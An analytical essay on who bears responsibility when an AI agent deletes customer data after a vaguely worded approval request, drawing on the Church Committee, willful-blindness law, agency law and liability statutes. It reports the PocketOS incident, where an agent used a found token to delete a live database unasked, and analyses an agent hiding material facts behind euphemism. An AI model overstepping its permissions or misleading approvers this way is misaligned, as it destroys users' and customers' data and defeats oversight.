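In 1975 a US Senate committee chaired by Frank Church published *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders*, which established that American officials had plotted to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo. The attempts on Castro failed, and Congolese rivals killed Lumumba, apparently without American involvement. Although the committee heard more than 75 witnesses, it could not establish whether any president had approved the plots.

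Much of the difficulty came from officials talking of "removing", "disposing of" or "getting rid of" a leader, which could mean killing him or driving him from office. In August 1960 the group that oversaw covert operations agreed that its planning would not necessarily rule out any activity that might contribute to "getting rid of" Lumumba. The next day CIA director Allen Dulles cabled an officer in the Congo that Lumumba's "removal" was an urgent objective. The CIA later sent poison, which nobody used.

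One official testified that he understood President Eisenhower to order the killing at a meeting that month. Others who attended such meetings did not recall any order like that. The senators thought it reasonable to infer that Eisenhower had authorized the plot, but the evidence was too ambiguous for them to make a finding.

Some of the vagueness was deliberate. Under the doctrine of "plausible denial", the CIA designed its operations so that the United States could deny involvement if another country discovered them. Officials then extended the doctrine to their own superiors, using indirect language so that a president could deny having known. Richard Helms, who ran covert operations from 1962, testified that he and his colleagues felt their job was to keep such things out of the Oval Office.

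The Church Committee's *Findings and Conclusions* called this extension absurd. It depended on superiors learning enough to understand a plan but too little to be responsible for it. A president who understands the euphemism knows about the plan and would be lying if he later denied knowing, while one who doesn't understand it has not approved the killing.

The closest parallel to the storage request is Dulles's 1960 briefing, because his subordinates chose the words. Richard Bissell, who ran covert operations before Helms, testified that he and a colleague had told Dulles "circumlocutiously" about a plan to have gangsters kill Castro. Both were certain that Dulles understood. The senators thought this likely, since Dulles already knew of the plot against Lumumba, which Bissell was also working on. But they judged Bissell's failure to use plain language inexcusable even if Dulles had understood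 him. An approver who understands a euphemism can give genuine approval, but that doesn't excuse the person who worded the request.

Bissell also supposed that Dulles had told Eisenhower and Kennedy in the same roundabout way. The senators refused to rely on this because it required too many assumptions: that Dulles knew, that he had gone privately to both presidents, and that both had understood him. Each time someone passes on a euphemism, it becomes harder to show that the person at the top agreed to anything.

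People who heard the same words took them in opposite ways. John McCone, who succeeded Dulles, wrote in 1967 that "dispose of Castro" and even "knock off Castro" had meant replacing the Cuban government. Helms took such language as authority to kill. Both men had reasons to prefer their own interpretation, since McCone was writing after a newspaper had alleged that the CIA tried to kill Castro, and Helms had let a plot continue. The senators suggested that experience of covert work might explain some of the difference, but admitted that two officials without that experience had also taken remarks about Lumumba as urging or permitting his death.

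In 1970 President Nixon pressed Helms just as hard to stop Salvador Allende from taking office in Chile, but this time Helms did not infer any authority to kill. He explained that he had already decided to have none of "that business" as director. So his interpretation of presidential pressure depended partly on what he was willing to do. If an agent interprets vague words according to its own preferences, its interpretation is poor evidence of what the principal permitted.

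### How the senators divided the blame

The Church Committee blamed both sides. It called the CIA officials' failure to inform their superiors "reprehensible" and found their excuses inconsistent. William Harvey, who ran the later attempt to use gangsters against Castro, said it had been too early to tell McCone in April 1962 and too late by August.

Their superiors were at fault for giving vague instructions, for never ruling out assassination and for not asking questions. In May 1961 Attorney General Robert Kennedy and J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, were told that the CIA was using the gangster Sam Giancana in secret efforts against Castro. The documents mentioned "dirty business". The senators found no evidence that either man asked what this meant, and called their failure to ask a dereliction of duty. They also held that the presidents should have known about the plots, even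 if their subordinates had not told them.

But they did not conclude that anyone had authorized a killing by failing to ask about it. They listed, among the dangerous practices of the time, the theory that approving a broad programme is enough to justify a specific act such as assassination.

A case from the Dominican Republic shows that an approver could uncover the real plan by asking questions. In February 1961 Bissell wrote a memorandum for President Kennedy about opponents of the dictator Rafael Trujillo who wanted arms for 300 men, explosives and remote-control detonators. Bissell knew that they hoped to kill Trujillo but did not mention it, and there is no record that any reader asked what the detonators were for. In May the CIA asked Adolf Berle, a State Department official, for permission to pass on machine guns. Berle noted that "on cross-examination it developed that the real plan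 was to assassinate Trujillo". He told the CIA officials that the United States wanted nothing to do with it.

### The legal test of willful blindness

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, reprinted by FindLaw), the US Supreme Court set out a test for people who avoid learning unwelcome facts. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The SEB fryer was made for sale abroad and carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. He failed to find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began supplying fryers to an American company.

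SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew its customers' sales infringed a patent. The Court held that willful blindness can count as knowledge if two conditions hold:

1. The person believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The person takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent person should have known of one but didn't. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too weak, partly because it required no active effort to avoid learning the truth. SEB still won, because a jury could easily find that Pentalpha had made such an effort by withholding information from its lawyer.

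The manager who suspected that customer data was included might not meet either condition. A suspicion may fall well short of believing that something is highly probable. The case would be stronger if the agent had used the same words a month earlier and the manager had then seen it delete dormant supplier accounts.

The second condition is harder to meet, because leaving a link closed is not obviously a deliberate action. Switching off a preview that shows which tables a command affects would be one, and so would asking a colleague to check the request while hiding the suspicion, which is roughly what Pentalpha did with its lawyer. But some of the lower-court decisions that the Court cited use looser language. One treats ignorance as deliberate if a person has facts suggesting that a crime is particularly likely and intentionally fails to investigate. By analogy, leaving the link closed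 in order not to know might be enough. Under the Supreme Court's own wording, though, the manager in the example looks more reckless than willfully blind.

Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that "willful blindness is not knowledge", because a person can think something is highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that the willfully blind are always as culpable as those who know, and suggested that this may depend on why they didn't look. But he thought a jury could sometimes infer actual knowledge from someone's attempts to avoid proof, since knowledge doesn't always require certainty. Some managers who don't open the link may therefore belong with those who understood the phrase. If a manager is all but certain that the request covers customers, not opening the link only keeps evidence of that knowledge out of the log.

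### Experiments on avoiding knowledge

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang showed how readily people avoid inconvenient facts in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006). In their experiment, as Spiekermann describes it in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013), participants chose between two ways of paying themselves and an anonymous stranger. Option A gave the participant $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave them $5 each. When participants could see these amounts, 74% chose B.

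Another group knew what they would receive but not what the stranger would. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be swapped, which would make option A better for both people. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not, and 86% of those chose A, which paid them $6. Among people who clicked and learned that A would hurt the stranger, only 25% chose it.

Like the participants, the manager who receives the storage request can easily find out more, in this case by opening a link to check what the mass deletion covers. Spiekermann argues that people have a duty to find out facts when doing so is easy and would help them act better, and this seems a clear case. The manager may have a weaker motive for not looking than the participants did, since it saves a minute or avoids an awkward decision rather than earning a dollar.

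Other researchers have repeated the experiment many times. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant. The share ranged from 16% to 73% depending on the setting. In one study, the share fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to see the information, and fell further when the screen showed it by default. Time pressure made people more likely to stay ignorant.

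Grossman and Hua note that inattention and limited memory, rather than excuse-making, may explain a sizable portion of the choices to stay ignorant. In a log, an unopened link looks the same whether the manager was avoiding the answer or just hurrying. To tell the two apart, the company would need other evidence, such as a message in which the manager voiced suspicion.

Warnings could make avoidance worse. Vu, who led a large review of these experiments, argues that moralistic messages threaten people's self-image and so encourage them to look away, though this needs more testing. A banner saying "You are responsible for any harm to customers" might therefore discourage a manager from opening the details. If the first screen showed the number of customer accounts, the manager couldn't avoid seeing it by leaving the details closed.

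### Vague instructions as a way of not asking

Sometimes the principal, rather than the agent, wants the wording to be vague. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. In the main task, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported it themselves, while others instructed an AI system to report for them.

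| How participants reported the roll | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting it themselves | 95% |
| Telling the system what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Choosing the data used to train the system | About half |
| Setting a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

To cheat with an explicit rule, a participant had to tell the system something like "report a six when I roll a two". Participants could avoid saying this by choosing a goal closer to profit. But unlike someone who writes a rule, someone who sets a goal may not know exactly what the system will do. The results therefore don't show how many participants wanted the system to lie and how many preferred not to think about it.

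Such cases weaken the assumption that vague words always hide a plan from the person approving it. A manager who says "just free up some storage, I don't need the details" may already half know what the plan involves and not want it spelled out. The same may have been true of the officials who wanted to "get rid of" Castro.

An AI agent may also be less likely than a human to refuse. When participants wrote instructions to cheat as much as possible in the die-roll task, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4, an older model, 93%. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on cheating in the task, written into the user's instructions. The senators had faulted administration officials for not explicitly banning assassination. A manager could similarly tell the agent never to delete customer accounts unless it has named them in its request.

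### Does the avoider consent?

Suppose the manager thought there was about an even chance that "stale records" included customer accounts, and clicked Approve without opening the link. On one view, the manager consented to whatever the phrase may cover. On the other, the manager did not consent to deleting the accounts but lost the right to complain about it.

People often agree to things they don't fully understand, which supports counting the approval as consent. For example, Millum and Bromwich point out that a patient can validly agree to take an experimental drug. The manager also had in mind that customer accounts might be involved, which weakens the argument from opacity.

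Ordinary opinion may also favour this view. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, discusses experiments in which people judged consent valid if the person giving it was capable of a free and rational decision. It made little difference whether the person had used that capacity or had, for instance, agreed to surgery without the relevant information. However, the participants were not judging a badly worded request.

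Another argument is that it would be unfair if avoiding knowledge prevented consent. A manager could then approve every vague request, benefit when things went well and disown the approval when they didn't.

The case against consent is that suspecting something is different from permitting it. A woman who lends her flat to a cousin may suspect that he will smoke indoors and decide not to ask, but that does not give him permission to smoke. "Whatever the phrase may cover" is also too broad, since "records" could include the payroll. Supporters of the consent view could limit it to what the manager suspected, but they would still need to explain how suspicion becomes permission.

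*Global-Tech* doesn't supply that explanation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the Supreme Court had never applied willful blindness, a doctrine from criminal law, to a civil patent case before *Global-Tech*. Courts use the doctrine to stop people from escaping responsibility for their own wrongs. If it also created consent, it would benefit the side that wrote the vague request. Taking away managers' right to complain is enough to stop them from disowning their approvals whenever it suits them.

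The better view is that avoiding knowledge is not itself consent, though some people who avoid knowledge also consent. A manager who thinks "if it includes customers, so be it" has accepted and permitted both possibilities. A manager who thinks "it's probably just duplicates, and I'd rather not check" has permitted only the deletion of duplicates. The second manager can't fairly complain of being surprised by what they suspected, but they can still complain that the agent failed to mention the unspent credit, which they had no reason to suspect.

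An approver's loss of the right to complain doesn't clear the agent, just as a victim's carelessness doesn't clear Saul's thief. If the agent or its designer used euphemisms because managers prefer not to ask, that preference is a poor defence.

### What turns on the answer

The two views differ on what an agent that has not yet acted may do. Suppose the manager approves the request and adds, "I'd rather not know whether that includes customers." If avoidance counts as consent, the agent may run the command. If the manager has only lost the right to complain, the agent still lacks permission to delete the accounts and must ask directly first.

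The two views also treat the company differently. A manager with the power to approve deletions can consent for the company, which then cannot complain about an act it permitted. Losing the right to complain, by contrast, mainly affects the manager. The company did nothing to avoid the truth, so it may still have a complaint against the agent's supplier, unless the law attributes the manager's suspicion to it. Neither view affects the customers, whose claims the manager had no power to waive.

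The difference would also matter if the agent ran the same command every month. If the manager's approval counted as consent to a monthly clean-up, the agent could keep deleting accounts until someone withdrew that consent. If the manager had only lost the right to complain about the first deletion, the agent would need permission before the next one.

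## Who is responsible for the harm?

Customers may have claims against the retailer because of the deletion, and the retailer may have claims against the firms that supplied the agent. Those firms may be a vendor, which sells the agent and designs its approval screen, and a separate developer, which trains the AI model the agent runs on. Whether the manager consented matters mainly to the retailer's claims against its suppliers.

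### What the company owes its customers

The retailer still owes the 2,300 credit holders their money, whatever the manager understood, because the manager had no power to waive their claims. But the deletion makes the debts harder to prove. After the seventh day, a customer who kept an email showing a $40 balance can prove their claim, but one who relied on the retailer's website may have no evidence. If the retailer insisted on documents, it would profit from having destroyed its own records. It should therefore accept any reasonable evidence, such as an old order confirmation.

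The retailer can't recover the credit itself from its suppliers, because it owed that money before the agent did anything. But it can try to recover the costs that the deletion added, such as the staff time spent working out whom it owes and any false claims it pays because it can no longer check them.

The other customers lost their order histories, which some may need for a warranty or a tax return. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to protect personal data against accidental loss, and people can claim compensation for damage that a breach causes them. The regulation also bars companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, so deleting long-dormant accounts may be lawful. But *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that a company must be able to demonstrate that it complied. A written policy on how long to keep accounts would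 help it do so, but a log entry showing that a manager approved a clean-up would not, because it doesn't show that anyone had considered the customers' data.

Some companies have tried to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay compensation, because a company is responsible for the information on its website.

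The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars this kind of defence. It added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under the section, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Because the section covers defendants that used the system, it applies to the retailer as well as its suppliers.

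The statute doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still present evidence about what caused the harm and whether it was foreseeable. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, they can also present evidence that other people or companies were at fault. The retailer could therefore point to the vendor's misleading request, but it would still owe the credit holders.

### Why consent still matters between the company and its suppliers

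Suppose the deletion costs the retailer $200,000 in lost sales and staff time. If the manager validly consented on the retailer's behalf, the agent did what the retailer had permitted, and the retailer will probably have to bear the loss. If the consent was invalid, or didn't cover customer accounts, the suppliers' software deleted the data without permission, and the retailer has grounds to ask the suppliers for some or all of the $200,000.

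So the retailer can owe its customers money and also have a valid claim against its suppliers. Similarly, a restaurant that serves contaminated food must compensate its diners even if it bought the food in good faith, and it can then claim against the wholesaler.

A manager's carelessness could reduce what the company recovers, even if the manager never consented to the deletion. Under California's ordinary negligence rule, as the California Legislature summarizes it, people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured party's own carelessness caused the injury.

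### What a human agent would have owed

Agency law gives a baseline. Suppose the retailer had hired a human contractor to manage its database, and the contractor had sent the manager the same seven-word request.

Section 8.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that are material to the agent's duties or that the agent has reason to think the principal would want. This duty covers facts that the agent knows, has reason to know or should know. The agent may hold back a fact if revealing it would violate a superior duty to someone else.

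The contractor wrote the command, so they knew it would delete customer accounts. They should have known about the credit, which a simple query would have found, and about the backup schedule if they managed the storage. All three facts were material. Putting the first behind a link the manager had no reason to open was not a reasonable effort to provide it.

The principal's statements can narrow this duty. A manager who says "don't send me table names" can't complain later about not receiving them. But the manager hasn't asked the contractor to leave out the fact that the tables contain customer data.

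Section 8.06 sets a stricter rule for consent to a disloyal act, such as profiting from the deletion at the company's expense. The agent must disclose every material fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, except facts the principal has indicated they already know or do not want to know.

That exception does not help the supplier against the manager who suspected that customer data was included, because the manager kept the suspicion private and the agent had no indication that the manager didn't want to know. Even when a manager says "spare me the details", this waives only the information, and the agent still has a duty to deal fairly.

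### Can the company accept the deletion afterwards?

Suppose the manager in the first version, who was thinking of duplicates, sees a lower storage bill on the second day and writes "Great work" to the agent. The supplier might say that the message ratified the deletion, even if the original approval did not cover it.

That argument fails under section 4.06 of the Restatement, because a ratification does not bind a person who made it without knowing the material facts. The manager was praising the removal of duplicates and still didn't know about the customers, so the message of thanks was as uninformed as the click.

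The result could be different if, on the third day, an engineer tells the manager that "some customer accounts were in there" and the manager replies, "That's fine, leave it." The manager still doesn't know about the credit or how many accounts there were. But under the Restatement's comments, a principal can choose to take the risk of not knowing. A court may infer that choice if the principal ratified without investigating, despite knowing enough that a reasonable person would have investigated.

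If the company learns everything on the third day and lets the backups expire, it may have ratified the deletion by its conduct. Even if it hasn't, it will struggle to recover a loss it could have prevented by restoring the accounts. But if restoring the accounts would also wipe out a week of new orders, the company might keep the deletion only because reversing it would be worse. Under Section 4.02, a ratification made to avoid a loss does not protect the agent from the principal.

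Under the same section, ratification can't reduce rights that outsiders have already acquired in the subject matter. The retailer's customers therefore keep their credit even if the retailer forgives its supplier.

### What changes when the agent is software

A human contractor who breached these duties could owe damages, lose the contract or call on an insurer, but software can do none of these things. The Restatement's 2006 comments say that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. They treat it as an instrument of the person who uses it, so its malfunction has the same legal consequences as that of any other instrument.

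This makes sense for customers, who can hold the retailer responsible for its software as they could for its delivery vans. It works less well between the retailer and its suppliers, because the duty to inform belonged to the agent. If the agent isn't a person, nobody automatically takes over that duty. The vendor sells a service and doesn't usually agree to act as the retailer's fiduciary, and the developer may never have dealt with the retailer.

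The retailer therefore needs another basis for its claim. It could rely on a promise in its contract with the vendor, or argue that the vendor was negligent. The negligence argument is good in principle, because a firm that designs software with permission requests should take reasonable care that the requests don't mislead. But American courts often refuse to let businesses use negligence law to recover purely financial losses, and limit them to claims under their contracts. The case can then depend on whether lost data counts as damaged property or as a financial loss.

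California's new section helps the retailer a little, because the suppliers can't defend themselves by saying that the model chose the words "stale records" on its own. But they can still say that the manager approved the request. That defence matters more now that the first is unavailable, so vendors have more reason to collect approvals, whether or not anyone understands them.

A retailer could close the gap by contract. It could require the vendor's agent to state, before any irreversible deletion, all the known facts that section 8.11 would require from a human, and make the vendor pay if the agent leaves one out. A large retailer may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small one usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract.

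### Vendor terms

Standard contracts for business software commonly provide the service "as is", exclude liability for lost data and profits, and cap any damages at the fees paid over a recent period. If the retailer pays $2,000 a month and the cap is twelve months' fees, it could recover at most $24,000 of its $200,000 loss, even if the vendor was entirely at fault.

Anthropic's consumer terms, as revised in 2025, make users responsible for actions its services perform on their behalf and warn that those actions may not turn out as the user intended. Companies buy under separate commercial contracts, but a retailer could easily find a similar clause in theirs.

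If such a clause makes the customer responsible for "actions the customer approves", the retailer can still dispute the meaning of "stale records" and deny that it approved the deletion of any accounts. Courts would tend to read a doubtful clause against the vendor that drafted it. If the clause instead covers "all actions taken through the account", it applies regardless of approval, and the retailer would have to challenge the clause itself. Courts in many American states refuse to enforce such limits on liability in cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, but a habit of soft wording may not count as either.

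A vendor that does have to pay may have a similar cap in its own contract with the developer. The vendor then bears the loss, even if the fault was in the model.

Two proposals in the US Congress, neither of which is law, would restrict these clauses. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act would stop developers from imposing terms that unreasonably limit their liability to deployers, the businesses that put AI systems to use. A deployer might be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) describes a similar ban in a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn. That draft would also make a developer and a deployer jointly liable if both contributed to a harm, so the injured person could collect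 the full amount from either.

### Product liability in Europe and the SAFE AI Act

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, revised in 2024 as Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can therefore claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

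The directive offers the retailer almost no remedy, because only natural persons can claim under it and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. The retailer's customers are natural persons, but the accounts were part of the retailer's business records, so the same exclusion will probably defeat their claims too.

The result would be different if someone using an agent at home approved "clean up old files" and the agent deleted years of family photographs. The owner could claim the cost of restoring them, and the manufacturer's terms could not exclude that claim. A court could reduce the compensation if the owner's fault contributed to the loss, so the clarity of the request would matter here too. An owner who had read "delete 9,000 photographs" before approving would be much more at fault than one who had read "clean up old files".

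US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors intend the draft as a minimum that states can exceed, so California's rule could remain in force alongside it.

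Under a rule like this, the credit holders would be third parties and could have a claim against the developer. The retailer would find it harder to make a claim because it was using the agent. The parties could also dispute the word "unintended". A developer would say that a deletion was intended if a user approved it, and the customers would answer that the manager intended only to tidy the database. A law meant to protect outsiders shouldn't depend on how the agent worded a request they never saw. A better test would be whether the user knowingly chose the harmful action.

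Another proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Like the SAFE AI Act, it concerns people outside the contract, so a company that approved a misleading request would still depend largely on its contracts.

### PocketOS, where nobody approved anything

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car-rental businesses manage reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a mismatch in login credentials. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created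 the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent deleted a storage volume to fix the mismatch. Nobody had requested or approved the deletion, which took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

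Railway later recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane. Crane had published his account before the recovery, when he believed the backups had been deleted along with the database.

Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its own safety rules and Railway for a design that let a single unconfirmed request destroy a live database. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse and left the model developer's responsibility for a later article. Cooper said the cause was a "rogue customer AI" that the customer had given a token with full permissions. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many people on the social network X thought user error could be equally to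 blame.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab said the company's system had simply honoured a properly authenticated deletion request. But he also said that Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, while the route the agent used did not, and that Railway had now added the delay there. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* read this as admitting some culpability.

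The two companies also disagreed about the token. Crane said that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, including ones restricted to a single project or environment, but conceded that it hadn't made the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. A token restricted to the test environment might have protected the live database, but most of the limits Abdelwahab listed concern where a token works, and Crane also wanted to limit what it could do.

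When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "you never asked me to delete anything". This agrees with Crane's account, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted. The "confession" also had none of the usual consequences, since the agent could not repay anybody.

PocketOS clearly had not consented, yet people divided the blame among the customer, the vendor and the host. A company that hasn't consented can therefore still be partly responsible. PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could find it, even if Railway's design made that mistake easy. The lack of consent also didn't change who had to help the rental businesses on Saturday morning.

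Crane proposed that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a person typing the volume's name. This would probably have helped, since anyone might have stopped on seeing the live database named in the confirmation. But if the agent had asked Crane to type a volume's name to "remove a mismatched test resource", and he had done so, the loss would have been the same and his critics would have had a record of his approval.

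### The approver as a moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can be blamed for its failure even though they had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human similarly protects the system and its makers.

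One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. Like the words "stale records", the light was accurate but misleading. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

An approval button can easily produce the same result. The vendor designs the screen, the model writes the request, and the company decides how many requests the manager has to handle. The manager only clicks the button, but the deletion is logged under the manager's name.

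*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives four conditions that distinguish real oversight from having a human only nominally "in the loop". The responsible person or organization needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for raising a problem or putting it right. A manager who lacks most of these is there mainly to take the blame. In this case, the manager could intervene by refusing, but had poor access to information because the request hid the important facts behind a link. Whether the manager had authority depends on whether company policy let them approve the deletion of customer accounts. Procedures would include someone to ask about a doubtful request, and time to do so.

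One reply is that approvers must have some duty to read what they approve. Companies ask for approval so that someone will check, and vendors would have no reason to write careful requests if nobody had to read them.

Another case that Elish discusses supports both sides. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, so the blame seems at least partly deserved. But federal investigators also criticized Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of its drivers. People are well known to stop paying attention when they watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, so a company that relies on them to stay alert shares the fault when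 they fail.

Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment let a clearly dangerous command through. A vendor that knows of such results can't reasonably treat an approval click as its main protection against disaster. A company that sends one manager two hundred approval requests a day can't reasonably expect the manager to read each one carefully.

A manager's duty when approving a request should depend on what the request shows and how much time the company allows for review. Managers should read what is on the screen and ask questions if it is unclear or if they know the agent can reach valuable data. They should not have to decode a database command to find out that a routine-looking request will destroy customer accounts.

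### Dividing the responsibility in the three versions

The retailer must honour the credit in all three versions. The manager does not personally owe the credit holders anything, because they dealt with the company. The versions differ in how the retailer and its suppliers should share the retailer's loss, and in how accountable the manager is at work. The divisions below would be fair if no contract set different terms. A cap on damages could leave the retailer with most of the loss in every version.

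The manager who approved the plan was thinking of duplicates. The suppliers should bear most of the loss because their agent had the relevant facts, chose the words and deleted the accounts without permission. The retailer should bear a smaller share if it gave the agent unrestricted power over the customer table or kept backups for only seven days. Those are its own decisions, much like PocketOS's decision to store the token.

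The manager's share of the responsibility depends on whether the mistake was careless. If the agent had used the same phrase every week for harmless jobs, the manager did nothing wrong. If the manager knew this agent handled customer accounts but still approved the request after a glance, some criticism is fair, and the retailer should recover somewhat less.

Responsibility should be divided between the vendor and the model's developer according to what each controlled. If the vendor's screen allowed only a short summary and put everything else behind a link, the vendor is mainly at fault. If the vendor instructed the model to state the type of data and whether the deletion was reversible, and the model failed to do so, more of the fault belongs to the developer. The vendor would still have to explain why it didn't test for such failures before selling the agent.

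A manager who knew the team's usage permitted the deletion of dormant accounts, so the retailer should bear the ordinary cost of losing them, including any lost sales to those customers. If the manager exceeded their authority, that is normally a matter between the manager and the retailer. It becomes the suppliers' responsibility if the retailer had told the agent who was allowed to approve such deletions.

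The suppliers should still pay for the harm caused by leaving out the credit and the backup limit. A manager who knew about the credit would probably have exported the balances first, at almost no cost, so the suppliers should pay for tracing the 2,300 customers. They should also pay for the loss of any accounts that the retailer would have restored in time if it had known about the seven-day limit, unless the manager already knew the backup schedule from other work.

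**The manager suspected and did not look.** The retailer should bear much more of the loss here than when the manager thought only of duplicates, and a roughly even split seems fair. The suppliers wrote a misleading request and had no clear permission to delete customer accounts. However, a company can't easily blame a supplier for a danger that its own manager had noticed. The manager also had the best chance to prevent the loss and decided not to open the link, which would have taken a minute. If the manager had accepted the possible loss of customer accounts, the retailer should bear that loss as it does when the manager knows the team's usage.

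This manager also bears the most responsibility at work, provided that the company had allowed enough time to check. If the company punished managers for delaying requests, discipline would be unfair, because the company would have taught them not to check. The suppliers should again pay for tracing the credit holders, because this manager had no reason to suspect the credit.
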